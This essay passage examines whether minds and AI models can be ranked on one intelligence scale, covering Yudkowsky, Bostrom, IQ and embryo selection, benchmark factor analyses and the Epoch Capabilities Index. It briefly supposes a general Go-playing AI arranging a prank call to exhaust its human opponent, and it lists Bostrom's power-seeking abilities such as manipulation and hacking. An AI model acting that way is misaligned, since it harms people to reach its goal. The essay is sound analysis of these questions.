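The distances between minds depend on what the forecaster measures. Alexander, who mentions neurons among other things, claims that by any objective measure the gap between mice and chimps is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, a chimpanzee about 28 billion and a person about 86 billion. A chimpanzee therefore has 400 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has only three times as many as a chimpanzee. But in absolute numbers the gap between chimpanzee and person is larger, at 58 billion neurons compared with 28 billion between mouse and chimpanzee. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, so a ranking by neuron count would put it well above Einstein.

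Comparing minds by their anatomy has a similar problem. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky's essay first appeared, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so even the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny in the space of brain designs. Another commenter rejected the idea of intelligence "as a scalar value."

For a forecast about AI, performance is what matters, and the human range of performance can be wide. Mac Hack VI entered chess tournaments in 1967 and played like a modest amateur. Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until thirty years later. Alexander discusses evidence of this kind in the same essay, and it counts against the forecast. Language models are harder to judge. Someone who placed GPT-2 at the chimpanzee and GPT-4 slightly above the village idiot would have expected an Einstein within about a year. Whether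 one came depends on which of Einstein's abilities the forecaster had in mind, and a position on the line doesn't specify that.

### Human variation and pigeon flight

Yudkowsky has denied more than once that the line is simply g with animals added. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) described g as an abstraction from millimetre differences in height among a species of giants. He cited Arthur Jensen for the finding that scores on different tests correlate, so the literature on AI risk does have one link to hereditarian research. But he called g a controversial interpretation of that finding, and he warned readers not to confuse it with the ability that separates people from other species.

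Yudkowsky developed the distinction on a page for Arbital, an explanatory website he helped to found. The text now appears without a byline on LessWrong's reference page on general intelligence. In his example, bees are born able to build hives and beavers to build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. He uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets people learn so many things they have no instinct for.

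He sets g aside because it concerns variation within the human species. Someone who wants to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up. Calculating a "Fly-Q", a factor that summarises how individual pigeons differ in speed and turning radius, would be little help. Every pigeon in the sample can fly, so Fly-Q would not measure the ability to fly. For the same reason, g vanished in the town of identical women.

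In his account of Spearman, he correctly gives the correlation between French and English marks as 0.67, but he takes this to mean that English marks predict 67% of the variation in French marks. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 45%. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, because he introduces g only to dismiss it.

Yudkowsky concedes that g is some evidence for general intelligence. If there were no general intelligence, he says, there would probably be no IQ either. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without any common ability. But Yudkowsky's view doesn't require a single common cause. He expects general intelligence to be a collection of algorithms, improvements and extra brain tissue that many different tasks draw on, which is close to Thomson's picture of overlapping elements.

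He puts more weight on the comparison between species, where the ability to land probes on Mars goes with the ability to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But only humans have either ability, so the two correlate perfectly across species, as do any two things only humans do, such as landing probes and cooking food. The comparison is good evidence that something sets people apart, but poor evidence about whether it is one capacity or several, or how much of it people owe to writing and schools.

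Generality matters to the risk argument because a more general system might take a wider range of actions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, could consider only legal Go moves. Yudkowsky imagines a more general system with the same goal. It might learn that its opponent is a person and that people play worse when they are tired, and then arrange a prank call to wake him the night before the match.

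AI safety therefore depends partly on how closely related different abilities are. Training an AI to drive only blue cars would not stop it from driving red ones, because the two abilities are almost the same. AlphaGo, by contrast, shows that a program can be superhuman at one thing and useless at everything else. Most disputes concern cases between these two. Yudkowsky observes that people who consider general intelligence more central expect abilities to be more closely related, and he treats this as a factual question that divides the field.

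A writer who infers a dangerous ability from a harmless one assumes general intelligence, meaning that a system that has learned one skill will soon be able to learn another. This assumption doesn't require ranking minds, because it could be true of two systems even if nobody could tell which was more intelligent.

### An IQ of 6,455

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped bring the argument to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). He begins with a ranking, writing in the preface that people owe their position on Earth to a "modest advantage in general intelligence" over other animals. Just as the fate of gorillas now depends on people, the fate of people would depend on machines that surpassed them in intelligence.

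Bostrom calls his general definition of superintelligence vague and divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds working together. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population, which would have 700,000 scientists of Einstein's calibre if one were born for every 10 billion people. Nobody there would need to be cleverer than people are now, and the average IQ would still be 100.

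The remaining form, quality superintelligence, does require a ranking. Such a mind would be as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Bostrom admits that the idea is unclear because nobody has met a mind above the human range. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of the book, explained it by comparing Einstein with "someone intellectually challenged". That comparison replaces a difference between species with a difference among humans, the kind that IQ testers measured.

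Bostrom refuses to use IQ for machines. If we somehow learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he says, we would have no idea what it could do. We wouldn't even know that it had the general intelligence of a normal adult, because it might only be good at test questions, as Legg and Hutter had also warned. A person's score of 130 is informative because psychologists know how people with that score tend to do at school and at work.

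A score of 6,455 also has no meaning as a rank among people. On the usual bell curve, only about one person in a hundred billion would score above 200, and roughly that many people have ever lived.

Bostrom replaces IQ with six abilities that would matter in a struggle for power: improving AI systems, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. A full superintelligence would greatly excel at all of them. This is the kind of dominance Good described, but over a much shorter list of abilities. Bostrom also rejects the old link between intelligence and merit. He writes that an intelligent system may be "neither inherently good nor reliably wise", and he tells readers not to pack every admirable trait into one concept.

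On the same page as the IQ of 6,455, he suggests that a superintelligent AI might be smart in the way that a person is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. Without this passage, the book would lose only a vivid comparison. But when he discusses how fast an AI might improve, he says that the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals the effort applied to improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. This equation treats intelligence as a quantity, and the book has no unit for it.

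The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with one well-defined dimension, and that the expectation of a rapid rise to superintelligence depends heavily on this simplification. He was right about that part of the book. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains more broadly that Bostrom neglects the nature of intelligence, and calls this the biggest problem with his argument.

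The claim about gorillas is also a premise. *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, a LessWrong reading-group guide to the book, asks why general intelligence should be the key to human success. People might instead have succeeded because they have better ways of storing knowledge and passing it on. If so, human history gives less reason to fear a machine that reasons brilliantly and more reason to fear one that can copy everything it knows to a million others.

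### Choosing embryos by IQ

Bostrom uses IQ when he discusses people. Before concluding that AI is the most likely route to superintelligence, he considers whether societies could produce much cleverer people. He writes that large-scale eugenics of the old kind would face "major political and moral hurdles" and take many generations, and that biotechnology will make it unnecessary long before then. Most of this is about whether eugenics would work, and a critic could fairly want him to say more about why it was wrong. He then estimates the gain from creating several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and implanting the one with the highest genetically predicted IQ.

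| Embryos to choose from | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

A short calculation reproduces these figures. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225. Suppose common gene variants account for half of this. About half of that share, or 56.25, varies among children of the same parents, so the standard deviation among the embryos is its square root, 7.5 points. On a bell curve, the highest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. Multiplying by 7.5 gives average gains of 4.2 and 11.5 points.

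The estimates assume complete knowledge of the relevant genetic variants, which geneticists don't have. In 2024 the Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was telling prospective customers to expect a gain of just over six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. That is about half of Bostrom's figure, and the company has a financial incentive to overstate the gain.

Bostrom also describes a way to get much larger gains, in which scientists would turn stem cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat the process. He puts the gain from ten rounds at up to 130 IQ points. The difficulty he raises about machines would also apply to an average IQ of 230, because there would be nobody to compare it with. *SRG 4*, from the same series of reading guides, refers readers to the ethicist Robert Sparrow, who calls such techniques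 "in vitro eugenics". Bostrom warns that governments might use selection to breed docile and obedient subjects.

These pages depend on the claim that genes account for part of the difference in IQ between individuals. They discuss choices within one family and do not compare races. They also add little to the argument about AI. Bostrom expects biological enhancement to be slow and to yield weak forms of superintelligence at best. He uses it mainly to suggest that cleverer scientists would eventually build the machines. His case that such machines would be hard to control does not depend on embryo selection.

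### Bostrom's email

Critics read the pages on embryos alongside a message that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He defended blunt speech, using as his example a sentence that called Black people more stupid than white people, and said that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He explained that he meant a difference in average IQ, and he used a racial slur to show how others would hear him.

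In January 2023 Bostrom learned that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material, and published an apology in which he repudiated the message as "disgusting". He called it unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He left it to people with more knowledge to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He also said he didn't support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood".

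Émile Torres and other critics thought Bostrom regretted his wording more than his claim. They saw the message, his answer about genes and his interest in embryo selection as parts of a single eugenic outlook. Defenders replied that he had written the message as a student and since withdrawn it, had named environmental causes, and had declined to judge a field outside his own. Oxford University investigated and, according to Bostrom, told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

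The critics have a point about genes, because Bird and colleagues describe a strong scientific consensus on the question that Bostrom left open. The message is also good evidence for a limited version of the descent claim, since Bostrom, who did much to develop the argument for AI risk, had accepted a hereditarian ranking of races, or something close to it, before he wrote about superintelligence. But nothing in his argument that machines could escape control refers to differences between races, so rejecting everything in the message does not refute any part of that argument.

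### IQ scores for AI models

People in the AI industry have been less careful than Bostrom about assigning IQs to machines. In early 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it felt like "every year we move one standard deviation of IQ", though he added that this was a "vibe" and not scientifically accurate. A standard deviation is 15 points, so at that rate a model starting at 100 would pass every human who has ever lived in about seven years, after which the claim would no longer mean anything.

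The journalist Maxim Lott runs a website, Tracking AI, that gives language models puzzles from intelligence tests and publishes their IQs. In April 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored 136 on Mensa Norway's online test, which would place a person in the top 1%. On a second set of puzzles, which Lott had kept off the internet, it scored 116. A likely reason is that its training data included the published puzzles or discussions of them.

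Even a score of 116 is hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent results on an IQ test can't justify assumptions about a system's abilities on other kinds of tasks. It also argues that a silly mistake on an easy question doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Psychologists interpret a person's score using a kind of record that nobody had for o3.

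Scores and remarks like these mostly serve as publicity, and few arguments rest on them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relied much more on a human scale in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that more computing power and better algorithms could bring another jump as large by 2027, to systems that could do the work of AI researchers.

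Aschenbrenner ranks AI systems by school age, much as Binet ranked schoolchildren by mental age. He could count the growth in computing power, but his forecast also assumes that the distance from preschool to high school is a fixed amount that can be added again beyond high school. School ages don't justify this, because pupils of different ages learn different things, and nobody has shown that the step from age 4 to 17 equals the step from 17 to a working scientist. He could have avoided the assumption by forecasting how large a programming job a system could finish without help.

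## Do machine abilities fall on one scale?

Aschenbrenner describes AI progress in school ages and Altman in IQ points, and both assume that AI models can be ranked on a single scale. This can be partly checked, because developers test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Researchers can treat the models as test-takers and look for a general factor among them, as Spearman did with schoolboys. Most who have tried have found one, and it is stronger than the one in people, though its cause is much less clear.

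### Factor analyses of language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023; final version in *Intelligence*, 2024), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share their work, and dropped those that looked like near copies of others. The twelve tests covered school arithmetic, algebra and statistics, law, medicine, passages about history, and common sense. In one common-sense question, a woman is trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and the model has to pick what most likely happens next.

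All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. In people the average is usually between 0.45 and 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in the human studies the paper cites.

The analysis was messier than these figures suggest. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but that model gave two of the abilities a negative variance, which is impossible. A model with only one factor fitted badly. The model that worked had a general factor, a smaller factor covering both knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. The three sets of knowledge questions also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so including all three was close to counting one test three times.

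Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests left out spatial ability, short-term memory and speed, and that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor. Long tests also raise correlations because luck affects the scores less, and a model can answer 10,000 questions without getting tired. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, which is still higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac named the factor "artificial general ability" but left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, since a model may have seen similar material in training.

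A later paper, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It presents this as evidence of a general capability but also as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The paper also introduces a new set of tests, and the case for them is stronger if the old ones are redundant.

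The number of factors also depends on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, who found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough range of tests for people, and that machines may need a different range.

### Models from different years

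A strong general factor can appear even when the tests measure no common ability. Suppose a researcher tests six models from three years on mathematics and law.

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2021 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2023 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 2023 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| F | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the marks in mathematics and law correlate at 0.92, and a single factor accounts for 96% of the variance. But within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. The factor reflects the passage of time. Developers used more computing power and better methods each year, so both marks rose, as cheese prices and the population of Mexico both rose in Gould's example.

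Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that some of these benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025, and models released years apart will differ on almost any task. The ranking may look quite different on a benchmark that includes only models from the past year or so.

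A better test is whether the factor persists among models of the same generation. Krakauer approached this by collecting scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so his main results come from the 19 models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variance.

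Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's rise over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line for its release date. The share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71. But he also finds that progress sped up around the middle of 2024, so fitting a straight line probably left some of the shared trend in the 77%.

He also analysed each period separately. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one component accounted for 92% of the variance. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it accounted for 77%. After that, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before answering. Only four models from this last period had enough scores, and he had to drop the science benchmark to include them. Among these four, one component accounted for 64%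 of the variance, with signs of a second that he could not confirm from so few models.

So the general factor persists within a generation, which is the best evidence that it is more than a side effect of time. The evidence is still modest, because seven models is a small sample and models released in the same half-year can differ enormously in size. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, correlated at 0.54 with its score on the general factor. A company that releases a large model and a small one in the same month will strengthen the general factor, because the large one will usually be better at everything. A stricter test would compare models that match in both release date and computing power.

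Krakauer calls the decline from 92% to 77% real and attributes it to developers specialising. Rising scores could also explain it. The models' average mark rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and a benchmark separates models less well as they approach full marks. Spearman made a similar point about the students at Columbia University.

Krakauer also removed the general component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that gains in one ability come at the expense of another, but much of this result follows from how the component is removed. His five benchmarks count almost equally towards it, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others.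 With five equally variable benchmarks, the average correlation is bound to be −0.25, so the negative average can't show a trade-off. The pattern of the remaining correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics went with science (0.59), and school arithmetic went with coding (0.53).

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Individual benchmarks are poor at measuring progress over many years. A test that is hard enough to separate the best current models gives all the old ones zero, and an old test gives nearly all the new ones full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join benchmarks together, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. Their model predicts the score of AI model m on benchmark b:

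score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%.

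A computer estimates C, D and α by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. That was enough because different benchmarks had scores for some of the same models. If one benchmark has scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and another has scores for GPT-5 and a later model, the method can compare GPT-4 with the later model even if no benchmark has scores for both.

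The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every C and every D would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

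GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5 scores 24.2 points above GPT-4, so the later gain is about 70% as large. The ratio of two gains doesn't depend on where the scale starts, but the percentage difference between two scores does. On the published scale, Astra's score is 11% higher than GPT-5's. If Epoch AI had set the two reference models at 30 and 50, Astra would score 67, which is 34% higher than GPT-5.

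Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. But *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of capability, and that benchmarks may do little more than rank systems in roughly the right order. The size of the index's steps depends on its formula, and another reasonable formula could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another.

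Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" can't capture everything a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. It still predicts well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the models span several years, so some of this success comes from newer models being better at nearly everything.

### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that a single number leaves out, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The largest component explains about half of the variance, and every benchmark listed has a positive weight on it. That is much less than Krakauer's 90%, probably because the benchmarks are more varied and cover fewer years.

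The next component is smaller, and its statistical significance is borderline. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the index's errors. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a benchmark of software repairs, as did Google's Gemini models on a benchmark that uses images.

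Epoch AI considers two explanations for why one component is so large, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". The deep explanation is that a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. The contingent explanation is that the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Early language models fit the deep explanation, since training on ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks, while AlphaGo fits the contingent one. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

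The deep explanation would support AI risk writers who infer dangerous abilities from harmless ones. On the contingent explanation, a dangerous ability will appear only when someone works on it or on something close to it. Useful work could still produce dangerous abilities, because some of them are close to useful ones. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious security flaws in their software in June 2026. That is more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. The same ability can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it.

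### Uneven abilities in 2026

A general factor among models doesn't mean that any model is equally good at everything. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions written for people with doctorates. By the summer of 2026 the best model scored about 95%, specialists in the relevant field scored about 81%, and educated people from other fields scored 22%, which is worse than guessing. On abstract visual puzzles, though, ordinary people have usually gotten nearly all the answers right while many models have done badly. The newest models have closed much of that gap. For any model that still has it, whether the model or an ordinary person is ahead overall depends on how much science and puzzles should count.

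The leading models are uneven too. GPT-6 Astra scores 167 on Epoch AI's index, yet OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra therefore improved much more in speed than in accuracy, but Epoch AI's index would include only the accuracy.

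Two models with the same total can also differ in ways that matter to their users. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported in September that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks. Astra cost about 40% as much per task. For a company whose budget limits how many copies it can run, this could matter more than a few points on the index.

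Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber abilities, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. The scores for a specific ability are therefore more useful for judging a danger that depends on it. The cyber index also includes benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so a model could improve on those without its general score changing.

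### A summary number and a ranking of minds

Decathletes compete in ten events, and a table converts each result into points. The total is useful for choosing a winner and comparing athletes from different years, but people don't take it to mean that the winner is the best at every event, or that it measures a single quantity in each athlete.

Epoch AI's index is a number of this kind. It can show that models are improving quickly, and that one model is probably better than another at the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. A ranking of minds, such as Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein, is a much stronger claim. A mouse has no place on the index because it can't take the tests. A person could have a place, but it would depend on the mix of science questions and puzzles in the benchmarks.

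Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad ability. The index's scores can be mistaken for IQs because they happen to fall in the range of high IQs. A person with an IQ of 167 would rank above all but about one in 250,000 people. Astra's score of 167 does not indicate a similar rank, because it follows from a decision to set GPT-5's score at 150.

### Choosing what to measure

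Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li argue in *Making Intelligence* (2022) that IQ tests and AI benchmarks also depend on values in the same way. Both set standards for comparing performance on tasks that people associate with intelligence, and choosing those tasks involves judgements about what is worth being good at. They draw on feminist philosophers of science, who had already made the point about IQ, and on the idea of a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They think no benchmark can be neutral, so they want designers to state their values and give reasons for them.

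When Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet IQ test in 1937, they dropped some trial items on which boys and girls differed most, because they thought those items were probably unfair. But Terman had treated the gap between upper-class and working-class children as a fact about the children. In both cases, he had to judge whether the difference in scores came from a flaw in the test, because the statistics could not settle that question.

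Epoch AI also has to choose what to measure, though its choices are less fraught. It looks for benchmarks that are diverse, widely used, not yet too easy and "economically valuable". A benchmark of paid office work meets the last condition more easily than one of comforting a grieving friend. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. A model's score therefore depends partly on how people have grouped the questions into benchmarks.

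The index can still be useful. A hospital that tests new nurses on drug doses has rightly judged that this skill matters. The problem comes when readers forget that judgement and treat the result as a measure of how good a nurse, or a mind, is in general. The likeness to IQ testing ends there, because a benchmark designer makes no claim about which people are superior.

### Generality in place of intelligence

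If intelligence is so hard to measure, researchers could instead measure generality, meaning how well a system does across a wide range of tasks, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose in *On the Measure of a Model*. They argue that people who test models for intelligence usually also assume that some fixed set of tasks represents it, and that it is a real property inside the system that explains the scores. They think researchers need neither assumption.

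They illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains her robot on all three sports, and it succeeds. The second decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot can't play polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" behind all three and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands. But the example assumes that the sports have little in common. If they shared a lot, such as balance and quick reactions, looking for what they share would be a sensible plan. The first robot is even supposed to learn something that transfers between the sports, which sounds rather like what the third engineer was looking for.

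Their evidence that intelligence tests mislead is also limited. They show that models' results on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, don't match their results on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer. This may mean that puzzles are a poor guide to usefulness, but it may also mean that voters like a friendly tone and neat formatting.

Dhar and colleagues define generality as a system's average performance over a set of tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the same form, but its weights come from the length of a computer program instead of the tasks people care about. Dhar and colleagues' weights are an improvement, since a company can count how often its customers ask for a translation. The ranking can still reverse when the weights change, as it did for Ada and Ben.

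They recognise that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some easy ones. So they also measure how far a system's successes are spread over tasks of different difficulty, and treat a small spread as a sign of generality. Taken alone, this measure can rate a weaker system as more general than a stronger one. Suppose a weak system can do every task up to difficulty 1 and a strong one can do every task up to difficulty 10, and neither can do anything harder. Their formula gives the weak system a generality of about 3.5 and the strong one about 0.11. To avoid this, a tester would have to report the difficulty of the tasks each system can do, as well as how consistently it does them.

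## Objections to "intelligence" that do not depend on its history

The head teacher who averaged Ada's and Ben's marks would have had to choose weights even if nobody had ever used an IQ test for eugenics. Philosophers and AI researchers have raised several objections of this kind to the concept of intelligence, about what the word means and whether anyone can rank minds. These objections apply to arguments for AI risk whatever Galton or Terman believed.

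### No neutral way to combine abilities

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they draw the opposite conclusion about measurement. They call intelligence "massively multidimensional" because there are so many possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others.

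They then consider what it would take to reduce intelligence to one number. Someone would have to divide all thinking into types of task, weight each type, measure performance on each, and choose a formula to combine the results. The formula could be an average, or it could give a low total to any system that did very badly at something important, however well it did elsewhere. They say that if a model built this way gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model will be about as plausible and give a very different number.

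Vision is one of their examples. Picking out a cup on a cluttered table takes a lot of processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to make computers do it. A measure that leaves vision out ignores much of what human brains do, but one that includes it has to weigh seeing well against solving verbal puzzles, and nothing in nature determines the weights. Using people as the standard doesn't help, because that favours whatever our species does well. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they can't spell, and a standard based on dolphins would mark us down for being unable to echolocate.

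The argument is convincing against precise scores but weaker against rough comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Nearly all the metrics therefore agree on this comparison, even though the choice among them is arbitrary. They also say that a single number loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. AI models' benchmark scores correlate strongly, so a single number loses less information about them, though benchmarks cover only a small part of what a mind might do.

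### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which is superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and can mix insight with errors that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns against expecting AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. Someone who waits for a humanlike machine as a warning sign could miss the arrival of a dangerous one.

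Programs that label images can fail in strange ways. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, and the program will confidently give it the wrong label. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took such failures as evidence that the programs' learning is superficial. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People make visual errors too, and we don't conclude that they can't see. In a well-known optical illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends.

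Testers therefore can't infer one ability from another. A system that miscounts the letters in a word might still find a security flaw in a bank's software, so a tester who is worried about break-ins has to test for break-ins. The failures still matter, because a self-driving car that misses a white lorry against a bright sky is unsafe however well it does everything else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep some advantages for as long as human brains and AI systems are built differently. They therefore think a system better than us at virtually everything is much less likely than one with superhuman strengths and some deficits. This forecast doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. The difference in construction explains why gaps exist, but developers may still close them, as they have largely done with abstract visual puzzles. Any remaining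 gaps would be reassuring only if they were in abilities a system needed to do harm.

### Minds adapted to different lives

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, went further in 2017. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, he argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence isn't a single dimension. He invited readers to try ranking eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a gorilla and a squirrel. A squirrel, he wrote, can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. He also pointed out that every living species has an equally long line of ancestors, so evolution isn't a ladder with people at the top. Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein looks a lot like such a ladder.

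In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), the roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer explains why such an ordering might not exist. The idea is that each animal's intelligence has evolved to solve the problems of its own surroundings. Ants survive in extreme climates and among chemicals that people would handle badly. Oudeyer says human intelligence is "not so good" when judged by the ants' problems.

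But this compares animals that live in different ways. AI systems and people would often act in the same surroundings, such as computer networks, markets and politics, where one can do better than the other at the same task. Grey squirrels have displaced red squirrels from most of England and Wales, partly because they digest acorns better and partly because they carry a virus that kills red squirrels. They didn't need to be superior overall to do this. Oudeyer himself says that a machine would have to cope with a fast-changing social world to count as intelligent among people. In 2021 he thought AI researchers were neglecting this, which is a reason to expect difficulty but not to rule out success.

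Kelly also argues from engineering that a general-purpose mind can't match specialised ones because designers face trade-offs, just as a Swiss army knife isn't the best knife or the best screwdriver. Trade-offs are severe when a design has fixed limits, and a Swiss army knife has to fit in a pocket. But a developer can give an AI system more computing power, and the system can run a chess program when it needs to play chess. Early language models beat specialised programs at many language tasks, which Kelly's rule would not have led anyone to expect. He notes that even after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. That is true, but tractors and lorries replaced working horses without being able to do everything a horse can.

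His best point may be about what he calls "thinkism", the belief that progress only needs more thinking. Nobody can cure cancer by reading every paper and reflecting on it, because some of the necessary data can only come from new experiments. This counts against predictions that a superintelligence would solve such problems in days. It counts less against predictions that it would take years, since an AI system could plan experiments and people or robots could carry them out.

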